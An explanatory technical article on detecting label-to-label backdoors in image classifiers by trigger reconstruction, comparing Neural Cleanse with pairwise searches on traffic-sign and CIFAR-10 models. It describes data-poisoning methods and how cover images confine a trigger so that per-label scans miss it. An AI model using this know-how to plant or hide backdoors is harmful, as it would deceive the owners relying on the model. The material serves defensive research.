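# Reconstructing triggers label by label to detect label-to-label backdoors, and what the search costs

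## Label-to-label backdoors and what a defender can search for

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, and most of it deals with backdoors that make the model assign one fixed label to any input containing the trigger. A label-to-label backdoor affects only inputs from one class, making the model assign them to one other class when the trigger is present.

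A defender can look for a backdoor in a finished model by trigger reconstruction, which uses optimisation to find a small pattern that acts as a trigger would. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, calls this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, and computationally intensive. A label-to-label backdoor requires even more computation, because the defender doesn't know which class the backdoor acts on or which class it leads to.

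### A classifier and a sticker

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list of K labels. In a neural network, the last layer produces one number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the chosen label is also the one with the largest logit. Changing a picture's label therefore means making another label's logit the largest.

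The running example comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs, changed the labels of those pictures to "speed limit", and trained a model on the altered dataset. They trained three models this way, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the stickers. The models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without a backdoor, so only the bomb lowered accuracy by more than a point. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

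In this example, the sticker is the trigger, stop signs are the source class (some papers write "victim class"), and speed-limit signs are the target class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, taken only from the classes the backdoor is meant to affect, that the model assigns to the target class. For the single-source attack, Gu and colleagues reported the sticker's effect only on stop signs, so their figures do not show whether a warning sign with the sticker kept its label. The running example assumes it did.

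The same trigger works on many different pictures because somebody has tampered with the model. The better-known adversarial example is a small change that an attacker computes for one particular picture to fool an unaltered model.

### Backdoors by source and target

Any backdoor with a single trigger can be written as a set of (source class, target class) pairs. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, also require that no class is paired with itself and that no source class appears in two pairs, since one sticker cannot send the same stop signs to two different labels. The familiar kinds of backdoor differ only in which pairs the set contains, as the table shows for a model with four labels.

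| Kind | Number of pairs, for K labels | Effect of the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Label-to-label | 1 | Stop becomes speed limit |
| Several-to-one | 2 to K−2 | Stop and yield become speed limit |
| All-to-one | K−1 | Stop, yield and warning become speed limit |
| All-to-all | K | Stop becomes yield, yield becomes warning, warning becomes speed limit, speed limit becomes stop |

A defender has little reason to rule out any pair in advance. Gu and colleagues implanted a label-to-label backdoor for each of the 90 ordered pairs of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. In the worst case, 0.09% of the triggered digits were not classified as the target label. They also built an all-to-all backdoor that made the network label each digit as the next one up, and it worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Digit recognition is an easy task, but the results don't suggest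 that any pair is resistant to a backdoor.

One model can also hold several backdoors, each with its own trigger. The Reese report describes models with up to four label-to-label triggers, and others in which one source class is mapped to one of two target classes depending on the trigger, for instance a red or a blue polygon.

Papers use different names for label-to-label and all-to-one backdoors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, call them "label-specific" and "universal". Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, call them "source-specific" and "source-agnostic", and the survey by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, uses "class-specific" and "class-agnostic". Reese and colleagues call the first kind "one-to-one" or "class-conditional" and the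 second "global". Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, which much of the later reconstruction literature builds on, call the first kind "partial" or "source-label-specific" and the second "complete".

The terms "partial", "source-specific" and "class-specific" also cover backdoors with several source classes, so a result for a "partial" backdoor may not apply to a label-to-label one. The least ambiguous terms are "all-to-one", "X-to-one" (any number of sources) and "one-to-one", which Xiang, Xiong and Li use. Gu and colleagues use "single target attack" to mean one source and one target, although the phrase could equally describe an all-to-one backdoor.

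### How the behaviour gets in, and why an attacker might keep it narrow

Attackers usually plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker takes some pictures of the source class, adds the trigger, labels them as the target class and mixes them into the training set. During ordinary training, the network fits these false examples along with the true ones and learns to treat the sticker on a stop sign as evidence for "speed limit". Someone who supplies only part of the data can do this without controlling the training. A contractor who trains the model or a stranger who posts a ready-made one for download can also plant a backdoor. Gao and colleagues also list attacks through tampered software libraries, training shared among many participants, and direct changes to the weights of a model already in use.

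An attacker who uses a single source class can poison less of the training data. In an experiment on a traffic-sign dataset, Tang and colleagues poisoned 200 images from each source class. With one source class, the poisoned images made up 0.5% of the training data, and the model classified 99.6% of triggered images from that class as the target class. With ten source classes, they made up 4.9%, and the success rate was about the same.

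Even when an attacker poisons only one class, the trigger tends to affect other classes too, which is known as collateral damage. An attacker who wants a narrow backdoor therefore adds pictures of other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which Tang and colleagues call cover images. The TrojAI organisers did much the same when they built their test models, so that each model would learn the mapping from source to target instead of just recognising the trigger patch. Cover images offset some of the reduction in poisoned data that comes from poisoning only one class.

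The other attraction for an attacker is that the backdoor causes fewer visible errors. If a sticker changed how the model classified every sign, anyone who tested it on a stickered sign might discover the backdoor. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, point out that if the trigger for a face-recognition system is a pair of glasses, somebody could expose the backdoor just by putting glasses on. They also suggest that more source classes may plausibly make an attack easier to notice, but they don't present this as a measured result. Tang and colleagues imagine a trigger that makes a face-recognition system mistake one crooked administrator for the chief executive but has no effect on other wearers. Wang and colleagues mention that an attacker may also restrict the trigger to certain classes because defences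 look for triggers that work on all of them.

### What the defender has and wants

The person scanning a model usually gets it after training is over. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis give the examples of a phone app whose users never see its classifier's training data and an old system whose training data no longer exist. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training.

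The defender has the model and all its weights, and can therefore compute how each logit responds to a change in each pixel. The defender also has a clean set, a modest number of correctly labelled pictures without triggers. These need not come from the training data. For example, if a dog-breed classifier was trained on one public database, the pictures can come from another. Abad and colleagues describe such a set as a standard assumption, and Shen and colleagues put its size at fewer than 20 images per class.

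The defender has no access to the training set, where poisoned pictures might be found, has no example of a triggered input, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor at all. Testing on the clean set does not help, because a competent attacker leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. In Gu and colleagues' 90 backdoored digit classifiers, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some competitions provide example models, labelled as backdoored or clean, on which a detector can be tuned. Xiang and colleagues called that help unrealistic in their 2020 paper, and their own method does not use it.

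From this position, a defender can try to find out whether the model is backdoored, which labels are involved (both source and target for a label-to-label backdoor), and what the trigger pattern is. The first two are the main criteria in what follows, because they determine what the owner does next. An owner who trusts the finding that a model is backdoored can discard it, and one who has to keep it knows which of its decisions to distrust.

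A defender can use the reconstructed pattern to filter inputs or retrain the model, and can still correctly judge whether the model has a backdoor if the pattern differs from the attacker's trigger. Some difference is expected because the search looks for the smallest pattern that works. Wang and colleagues note that this pattern may be smaller than the attacker's trigger or look different from it.

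### The short route

Trigger reconstruction relies on the idea that an implanted trigger is a shortcut into the target class. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional drawing, which is easy to recreate with invented numbers.

Suppose a model places every sign on a line, with speed-limit signs between 0 and 3, stop signs between 3 and 6, and warning signs between 6 and 9. The model's answer changes at the decision boundaries, 3 and 6. A single shift that turns every stop sign into a speed-limit sign has to move even the farthest stop sign, near 6, past the boundary at 3, so the shift must be about 3. Turning every warning sign into a speed-limit sign takes a shift of about 6.

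Poisoned training adds a second direction, at right angles to the line, which measures how much of the sticker is present. A stop sign that moves one unit in this direction becomes a speed-limit sign, wherever it was on the line. The smallest shift that turns all stop signs into speed-limit signs therefore drops from 3 to 1. If the backdoor is label-to-label, the same one-unit move leaves a warning sign as a warning sign, and the smallest shift that turns all warning signs into speed-limit signs remains 6.

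In symbols, let δ(s→t) be the size of the smallest single pattern that moves the inputs of class s to class t, and let |T| be the size of the implanted trigger. For the attacked pair,

δ(s→t) ≤ |T|,

because the trigger is itself one of the patterns that do the job. This half of the argument is close to a matter of logic. It needs only the qualification that real triggers move most inputs and not all, so that in practice a search asks for a set share, such as 80%.

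The search also assumes that, for pairs nobody attacked, δ is much larger than |T|. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis had some reason to expect this, because earlier work on cleanly trained networks had found that a single change that moves every image of a class into another must be far larger than a change tailored to one image. But no theorem guarantees this gap. A large trigger can close it by raising |T|. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a square all-to-one trigger on traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the reconstructed pattern was no longer small enough to stand out. Two classes that look alike can also close the gap by lowering δ, since a small pattern may turn one into the other even without an attack.

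Size is also a useful measure only for some kinds of trigger. TrojAI included triggers that tint the whole picture, as a photo filter does, and a search for a compact patch is the wrong method for finding them.

For a label-to-label backdoor, the bound holds for only one of the K(K−1) label pairs, so the choice of clean pictures matters. In the invented example, a search using only stop signs can find the route of length 1. A search for one pattern that moves both stop signs and warning signs cannot rely on the sticker, because the warning signs must still move 6 units.

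## Searching for one trigger per output label

The simplest search ignores the source class. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was the first widely used method of this kind. For each label, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to clean pictures from all the other classes. A model with K labels therefore needs K searches, which produce K candidate triggers. The defender compares the triggers' sizes and suspects a backdoor if one is much smaller than the rest. Wang and colleagues designed the method for all-to-one backdoors.

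### One search

A candidate trigger consists of two arrays. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Stamping the trigger on a picture x gives a new picture x′:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · pattern

The formula applies to each pixel separately, with the same mask value for all its colour channels. The pattern fully replaces the picture where the mask is 1, leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0, and blends equally with it at 0.5. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1. The search also allows the values in between because an optimiser makes small changes and needs a measure of whether each one helps.

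For a candidate label t, the search adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise

−log p(t | x′) + λ · (sum of the mask),

averaged over the clean pictures. The first term is the cross-entropy, in which p(t | x′) is the probability that the model gives to label t for the stamped picture. This term is zero when the model is certain of t, and it grows as the probability falls. The second term is the size of the trigger multiplied by a weight, λ. An opaque 4-by-4 square has size 16. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

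If λ is too small, the mask covers more of the picture than it needs to, but if λ is too large, the mask shrinks to almost nothing and the pictures keep their old labels. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the model assigns the candidate label to more than 99% of the clean pictures once the trigger is added.

The paper's first author published the program that does this, and the full rule is in *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018). With the default settings, λ starts at zero, so the search first finds any pattern that works, whatever its size. Once at least 99% of the pictures have reached the label for ten steps in a row, the program gives λ a positive starting value. After that, ten successful steps in a row multiply λ by 1.5, and ten unsuccessful ones divide it by about 1.8. Raising λ shrinks the mask until the trigger begins to fail. Lowering λ then relaxes the penalty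 on size, and the cycle repeats. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached at least 99%. It stops early when λ has gone both up and down and the best size has not improved by more than 1% for twenty steps.

For some labels, the search may never reach 99%. λ then stays at zero, and the program returns the last mask it tried. The size of that mask means little, because the loss never penalized it.

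### Comparing the sizes

After K searches, the defender has K sizes and must decide whether the smallest is abnormal. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a label is then

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

Suppose the triggers for five labels have sizes 20, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The median is 70, the distances from it are 50, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median of those distances is 10. The smallest size has an anomaly index of 50 / 14.8, or about 3.4. The same size is only 1.6 ordinary standard deviations below the mean. This is because the extreme value lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, while it has little effect on the two medians.

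Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1 / 0.6745 is 1.4826. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

Their code repository includes a backdoored model for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 labels. For this model, Wang and colleagues print a median size of 64.47, a deviation of 13.24 and a size of 16.12 for label 33. The anomaly index is therefore

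(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65.

The value printed as "MAD", 13.24, already includes the factor 1.4826. The unscaled value is 8.93, and applying the factor a second time would give an index of only 2.46. The threshold of 2 corresponds to a size of 38.0, and only label 33 is below that size.

Wang and colleagues overstate what the threshold shows when they write that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. If the trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall more than two standard deviations below the median, or about 29 labels in a clean model with 1,283. The clean model of that size in their experiments had no label with an index above 2, so its trigger sizes cannot have been close to normally distributed. Wang and colleagues also note that the distribution is asymmetric. The threshold is best treated as a rule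 of thumb that separated clean models from backdoored ones in their experiments.

### Results on all-to-one backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four by data poisoning, adding a trigger to between 10% and 20% of the training pictures. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the picture, and it caused each finished model to assign at least 97% of test pictures to the target label. The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from earlier work on an attack in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. Their triggers covered 7% of the picture.

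| Model | Task | Labels | Size of implanted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| PubFig | Faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| YouTube Face | Faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Trojan Square | Faces | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | Faces | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. In every backdoored model, the target label needed a much smaller trigger than any clean label, although the outlier test also wrongly flagged some clean labels in two of these models. The two Trojan models share one clean counterpart, so the comparison covers six backdoored and five clean models.

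Later tests were less favourable. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran the published code on four larger network designs, with 19 to 152 layers. They trained one clean and one backdoored model of each design on each of two datasets, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects with ten labels. The backdoors were all-to-one and the triggers covered only 3.5% of the picture, so Neural Cleanse should have found them. It classified both models correctly in only one of the eight combinations of design and dataset, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. In two combinations it classified both models as backdoored, and in the other five it classified both as clean. Nine of its sixteen verdicts were correct, where guessing would average eight. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract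 features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, but they did not test this explanation. They still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three defences they examined.

### How closely the reconstruction matches

For the four poisoned models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the white square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing and others had the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on size removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

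The match was much worse for the Trojan models. The reconstructed triggers appeared elsewhere in the picture and were smaller than the originals, by about eleven times in one model and six times in the other. Even so, all six reconstructed triggers sent more than 97.5% of pictures to the target label. The authors think that retuning particular neurons also affects others, so many different patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest.

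The mismatch matters when the owner wants to repair the model. Wang and colleagues tried to disable the backdoor in Trojan Square by removing the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3% of pictures. Retraining worked better. After one pass over clean pictures, with the reconstructed trigger added to a fifth of them and the correct labels kept, the attacker's trigger worked on 3.7%.

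### What the defender has to choose

The number of clean pictures is one of several choices that can change the search's verdict. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used the whole training set, which a defender rarely has. When they repeated the tests with half of the test set, the indexes again stayed above 3 for backdoored models and below 2 for clean ones. For PubFig, half of the test set was only 325 pictures, or about five per person.

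Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, note that researchers have rarely studied how many pictures a search needs. Their method uses one. It makes 40 noisy copies of the picture, averages the model's outputs for them, and changes the picture step by step to raise the averaged probability of the candidate label. Instead of penalizing the pattern's size, it sets a fixed limit on the total change. Every label gets the same limit, so the pattern's size can't identify the target label. Sun and Kolter instead add each pattern to other clean pictures. The pattern for the true target label shifts the model's predictions for those pictures toward that label too, while patterns for other labels have little effect. The method assumes that the backdoor works on the defender's starting picture.

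The defender also sets the success threshold. Wang and colleagues found that detection was not sensitive to it, though they give no figures. A stricter threshold tends to produce larger triggers, because the pattern must work even on the pictures that are hardest to misclassify. If the threshold is higher than the implanted trigger's success rate, that trigger fails the threshold, and its size is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the size of the trigger the search should find. In three of the four poisoned models, the white square worked on only about 97% of test pictures, but the reconstructed triggers were still smaller than the square.

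The stopping rule matters because the optimiser can settle on a pattern much larger than the smallest one that works, so a large reconstructed trigger is weak evidence that no small one exists. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives an example in which the aim was to make a normally trained model assign pictures of loggerhead turtles to another class. Neural Cleanse produced a pattern that changed about 27,000 pixels and worked on 28% of the pictures. The paper's own optimiser found one that changed 822 pixels and worked on 70%.

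Measuring a trigger's size by the sum of its mask gives 16 opaque pixels and 32 half-transparent ones the same size, 16. Wang's program also offers the square root of the sum of squares as an option. By that measure the opaque pixels have size 4 and the half-transparent ones about 2.8, so the search would favour a faint, spread-out trigger. Counting the changed pixels would favour the opaque one.

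These settings interact and are easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues warn in their repository that they have seen several cases of poor detection caused by a wrong configuration. The user must supply the picture size, the preprocessing method and the number of labels, and may also need to adjust the learning rate and the starting value of λ. Sun and Kolter also consider the balance between success and size hard to set without expertise or a careful search.

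### Why the outlier test needs enough labels

The outlier test compares labels with one another, so it fails when there are too few of them. Qiu and colleagues prove that it can never raise an alarm for a model with two labels. Let the two trigger sizes be a and b, with a smaller than b. Their median is (a + b)/2, and both sizes lie at the same distance from it, (b − a)/2. The MAD is the median of two equal distances, so it is also (b − a)/2. The anomaly index is therefore

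[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67.

The trigger sizes cancel out, so a model whose two labels need triggers of 5 and 5,000 pixels has the same index as one whose labels need triggers of 99 and 100 pixels.

With three labels the index can vary, but it depends heavily on chance. Suppose the reconstructed trigger has size 10 for the target label and sizes 60 and 61 for the two clean labels. The median is 60, the distances from it are 50, 0 and 1, and the MAD is 1, which gives an index of about 34. If the 61 were 100 instead, the MAD would be 40 and the index would fall to 0.84, even though the backdoor would be just as easy to trigger.

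The problem shrinks as the number of labels grows, with no sharp cutoff. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) used simulated normal data to measure the error of the scaled MAD for samples of 2 to 100 values, and describes its bias as serious when samples are small. A ten-label classifier, such as one trained on MNIST, gives the test only ten sizes.

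### What the method assumes about the backdoor

Even with enough labels, Neural Cleanse works only if most of them are clean. Each additional target label adds another small trigger size, which lowers the median and widens the spread. When Wang and colleagues put several backdoors into one model, each with its own target label, the outlier test worked with up to 3 target labels out of 10 in MNIST, 8 of 43 in GTSRB, 24 of 65 in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face. With more target labels than that, the searches still reconstructed the triggers correctly, and in GTSRB every target label still had a smaller trigger than every clean one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye.

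Several triggers that lead to the same label may need several rounds of detection and repair. Wang and colleagues gave one GTSRB label nine triggers, in different positions. The first round dealt with only one trigger, and it took three rounds to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. One round is enough for an owner who only wants to know whether the model is backdoored.

The method also assumes that one trigger works on every source class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor that affects only some source classes would be hard to detect this way.

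The remaining assumption is that the backdoor trigger is small compared with the triggers that clean labels need. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face, but only up to 18% in MNIST. They attribute the difference to YouTube Face having more labels, because clean labels tend to need larger triggers in models with more labels.

Several later methods drop the requirement for a small patch. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) makes the way the attacker constructed the trigger part of the search problem, so one framework can cover patches and other kinds of trigger. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeBackdoor, which searches through a range of shapes, patches and blended patterns. DeBackdoor needs a clean set smaller than 1% of the training data and access to the model's outputs, but not its weights.

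*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also searches for a trigger for each label, but it limits the trigger's size and compares success, rather than the other way round. It inspects CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text, after someone has adapted it to a new task. For each candidate label, it looks for a faint change to the whole picture that alters no colour value by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It then compares how often the change succeeds and how low the loss falls for each label, and raises an alarm if one label stands out.

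Their method judged 47 of 50 models correctly, using 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task and 50 candidate labels per model. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.973. Neural Cleanse, which Jindal and colleagues adapted to the same models, scored 0.495, about the same as guessing. The comparison favours the new method, since most of the attacks used triggers spread over the whole picture. But like Neural Cleanse, the new method searches for a single change that makes the model assign the candidate label to pictures of every kind.

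## Whether a per-label search finds a backdoor with one source class

A per-label search usually doesn't find a backdoor with one source class. It looks for a single pattern that moves pictures of every other class to the candidate label, but a label-to-label trigger only has to move pictures of one class. In two published experiments, Neural Cleanse identified the correct target label in 6.5% to 64% of the models with such a backdoor. The higher figures come from models whose triggers also affected classes the attacker had not chosen.

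### Why one source class counts for so little

Suppose the clean set has the same number of pictures of each class, and the sticker makes the model classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign but has no effect on other signs. In a model with 43 labels, the search for "speed limit" uses pictures from the 42 other classes, and the sticker changes the model's output for only one of those classes, or 2.4% of the pictures. With K labels, the share is 1/(K−1), which is 11% for 10 labels and 0.1% for 1,000. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that sends 99% of the pictures to the target label.

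The effect on the loss is just as small. If the model gives every unstamped picture a probability of 0.001 for the candidate label, each picture's cross-entropy is −log 0.001, or about 6.9. It drops to roughly zero for a picture that the trigger moves to that label. A trigger of size 16 adds 16λ to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if the average cross-entropy falls by more than 16λ.

| Backdoor | Share of pictures moved | Fall in average cross-entropy | λ below which a trigger of size 16 pays off |
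|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, any number of labels | 100% | 6.9 | 0.43 |
| Label-to-label, 10 labels | 11% | 0.77 | 0.048 |
| Label-to-label, 43 labels | 2.4% | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| Label-to-label, 1,000 labels | 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.0004 |

Wang's program starts with λ at zero, so the penalty does not rule out the sticker at the outset. The requirement to move the other classes remains, however. Write δ(all→t) for the size of the smallest pattern that moves every other class to t. Such a pattern moves each class taken singly, so for every class s other than t,

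δ(all→t) ≥ δ(s→t).

The hardest class to move therefore sets a lower limit on the size of the reconstructed trigger. A label-to-label backdoor reduces δ(s→t) for only one class, so the limit falls only if the attacker chose the hardest class. The sticker could still make the reconstructed trigger a few pixels smaller by replacing whatever part of the pattern moved stop signs. But a pattern that moves 41 kinds of traffic sign will probably move most stop signs too, in which case the sticker makes it no smaller. With 1,000 labels, the search does not have to move the source class at all, because a pattern can fail on nine whole classes and still reach 99%.

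Lowering the success threshold enough for the sticker to qualify by itself would also shrink the triggers found for clean labels. The threshold would have to fall to about 11% for 10 labels or 2.4% for 43, and at that level any clean label could qualify through the one class that most resembles it.

This argument is based on the definition of the search, and the numbers in the table are invented. It also assumes that the trigger does nothing outside its source class, which is often false.

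### Why the search sometimes succeeds all the same

The search can still succeed because the trigger can also cause pictures from classes other than the source to be misclassified as the target, an effect called collateral damage. Xiang and colleagues measured it in 50 image classifiers with ten labels, each with a backdoor from one class to one other class. They added each model's trigger to 1,000 test pictures from each of the eight remaining classes and counted how many the model assigned to the target class. Many of the models assigned large shares of the pictures from some of these classes to the target. The researchers' explanation is that pictures from some classes share features with those of the source class, and the poisoned training was not precise enough to separate them.

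Tang and colleagues found the same effect in GTSRB models trained with 200 poisoned pictures from one class. When they stamped the trigger on pictures from all classes, 54.6% went to the target label, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the backdoor had been confined to its source. Poisoning 2,000 pictures of the same class raised the share to 67.1%, and spreading the 2,000 over ten classes raised it to 95.8%, so a backdoor with ten nominal sources out of 42 behaves almost like an all-to-one backdoor.

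Resemblance cannot fully explain this, because Tang and colleagues also stamped the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, and the model with 200 poisoned pictures assigned 98.7% of them to the target label. The trigger alone was apparently enough for the model to assign that label. When the trigger is on a real traffic sign from another class, the sign's own features support its original label, which would explain why nearly half of those pictures kept it.

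A per-label search can find a backdoor with one source class if the collateral damage is extensive. With ten labels, a trigger that works on 98% of source pictures meets an 80% success threshold only if it also moves an average of 78% of the pictures in the other eight classes. A trigger that moves 54.6% of all pictures is well short of a 99% threshold, so the search must add something to it that moves the rest. The result may still be smaller than the triggers for clean labels, because the original trigger already moves more than half of the pictures.

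Tang and colleagues checked this in five models whose triggers affected different shares of all pictures. The larger the share, the smaller the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the target label. When the share reached 50%, the trigger's size fell below the lower quartile for clean labels, which they count as an outlier. This criterion is lenient, because a quarter of the clean labels also fall below that quartile. The experiment supports the link between collateral damage and trigger size but does not establish that a 50% share is enough for an anomaly index above 2.

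### How an attacker narrows the trigger

An attacker can remove most of the trigger's effect on other classes by adding cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Without them, every training picture with the sticker is labelled "speed limit", so the network can predict the label from the sticker alone, whatever sign is underneath. If the attacker adds warning signs that carry the sticker and keep the label "warning", the rule "sticker means speed limit" fails on those pictures, and training pushes the network away from it. A rule that fits all the pictures has to combine the sticker with the features of a stop sign.

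Very few cover images are enough to largely confine the trigger to the source class. Tang and colleagues kept the poisoned pictures at 2% of the GTSRB training data and varied the number of cover images. With cover images at 0.1% of the data, or about 40 pictures, the trigger moved 12.1% of pictures from other classes to the target label. With cover images at 1%, it moved 4.7%. In their models without cover images, poisoning a similar amount of data from one class had moved about 60% of all pictures. The attack success rate on the source class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0% throughout, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall.

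An attacker can also take cover images from only some classes. Tang and colleagues used two in the models on which they tested Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues propose making an attack more selective by using cover images from every class except the source and the target, but they did not try it. Their own backdoored models had no cover images, so a per-label search should find those backdoors more easily than the ones in Tang and colleagues' models.

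### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues used a modified search in the one test they report of a label-to-label backdoor, so it gives no result for the ordinary per-label search. Xiang and colleagues ran the direct comparison. They trained 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10, all with the same 20-layer network design, ResNet-20, and divided them into four groups of 25:

- Models with a four-pixel trigger and one source class. The trigger changes one colour channel in each of four randomly chosen pixels.
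- Models with a chessboard trigger and one source class. The trigger brightens every second pixel by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody can see.
- Models with the same kind of chessboard trigger and nine source classes, so that the backdoor is all-to-one.
- Clean models.

In both one-source groups, the backdoor made the models classify automobiles as trucks. For these groups, the attackers added 1,000 poisoned automobile pictures to 50,000 clean training pictures. For the third backdoored group, they added 100 from each of nine classes, so the poisoned share of the training data was nearly the same in all three groups. Average attack success rates were between 97.4% and 99.0%, and average accuracy on clean pictures was within 0.3 percentage points of the clean models' 91.5%.

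The researchers ran four variants of Neural Cleanse and five variants of their own method, a pairwise search that uses pictures of one source class at a time. For each model, both methods received 100 clean pictures per class. The pairwise search raises an alarm when the smallest pattern would have a probability below 5% in a clean model. The table gives the share of the 25 models in each group.

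| Method | Four pixels, one source: detected | Chessboard, one source: detected | Chessboard, nine sources: detected | Clean: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.5, sum of mask | 36% | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.5, root of summed squares | 56% | 64% | 100% | 28% |
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.0, sum of mask | 40% | 28% | 100% | 24% |
| Neural Cleanse, λ = 1.5, sum of mask, threshold 50% | 36% | 16% | 88% | 4% |
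| Pairwise search, five variants | 92–100% | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The two chessboard groups in the table have the same kind of trigger, the same network and nearly the same number of poisoned pictures, but differ in the number of source classes. The first variant of Neural Cleanse found the target label in all 25 models with nine source classes and in 4 of the 25 with one. So neither the trigger's faintness nor its spread over the whole picture can explain the misses.

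An alarm from that variant is also hard to interpret, because it correctly flagged 4 one-source chessboard models but wrongly flagged 4 clean ones. The variant that measures size by the square root of the summed squares detected more, but it also wrongly flagged 7 of the 25 clean models. Changing the limit for the anomaly index does not help, because the highest indexes in the clean models overlap with those in the one-source chessboard models.

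The last variant of Neural Cleanse partly tests the lower threshold, since it required a trigger to move only 50% of the pictures, while all the others required 80%. It detected no more one-source models than the first variant, as expected from the dilution argument, because 50% is still far above the 11% that a perfectly selective trigger moves. The last variant raised fewer false alarms but missed 3 of the 25 all-to-one backdoors.

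The pairwise search had to meet a stricter criterion than Neural Cleanse. Both had to raise an alarm and name the right target label, but the pairwise search also had to name the right source class. If naming the target is enough, all five variants of the pairwise search detected every one-source chessboard model. Every wrong source they named, in either group, was a class on which the trigger worked more than 88% of the time because of collateral damage. Such an error matters to an owner who wants to know which inputs the backdoor affects, but the answer is not exactly false, because the model does send that class to the target when the trigger is present.

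The alarm limit mattered less for the pairwise search. With the limit at 1%, its worst variant still detected 84% of the four-pixel models. With the limit at 20%, no variant raised a false alarm on more than 2 of the 25 clean models.

### How far to trust that comparison

Xiang and colleagues, who ran this comparison, had designed one of the two methods, and they did not use the published version of Neural Cleanse. They fixed λ at 1.5 or 1.0 and describe 1.5 as the default value. In Wang's program, λ changes during the search, and 1.5 is the factor by which it rises. For some models, the search with a fixed λ never reached its success threshold for certain labels, and Xiang and colleagues discarded the sizes for those labels. A version that adjusted λ might have done better, although theirs worked on most of the all-to-one backdoors.

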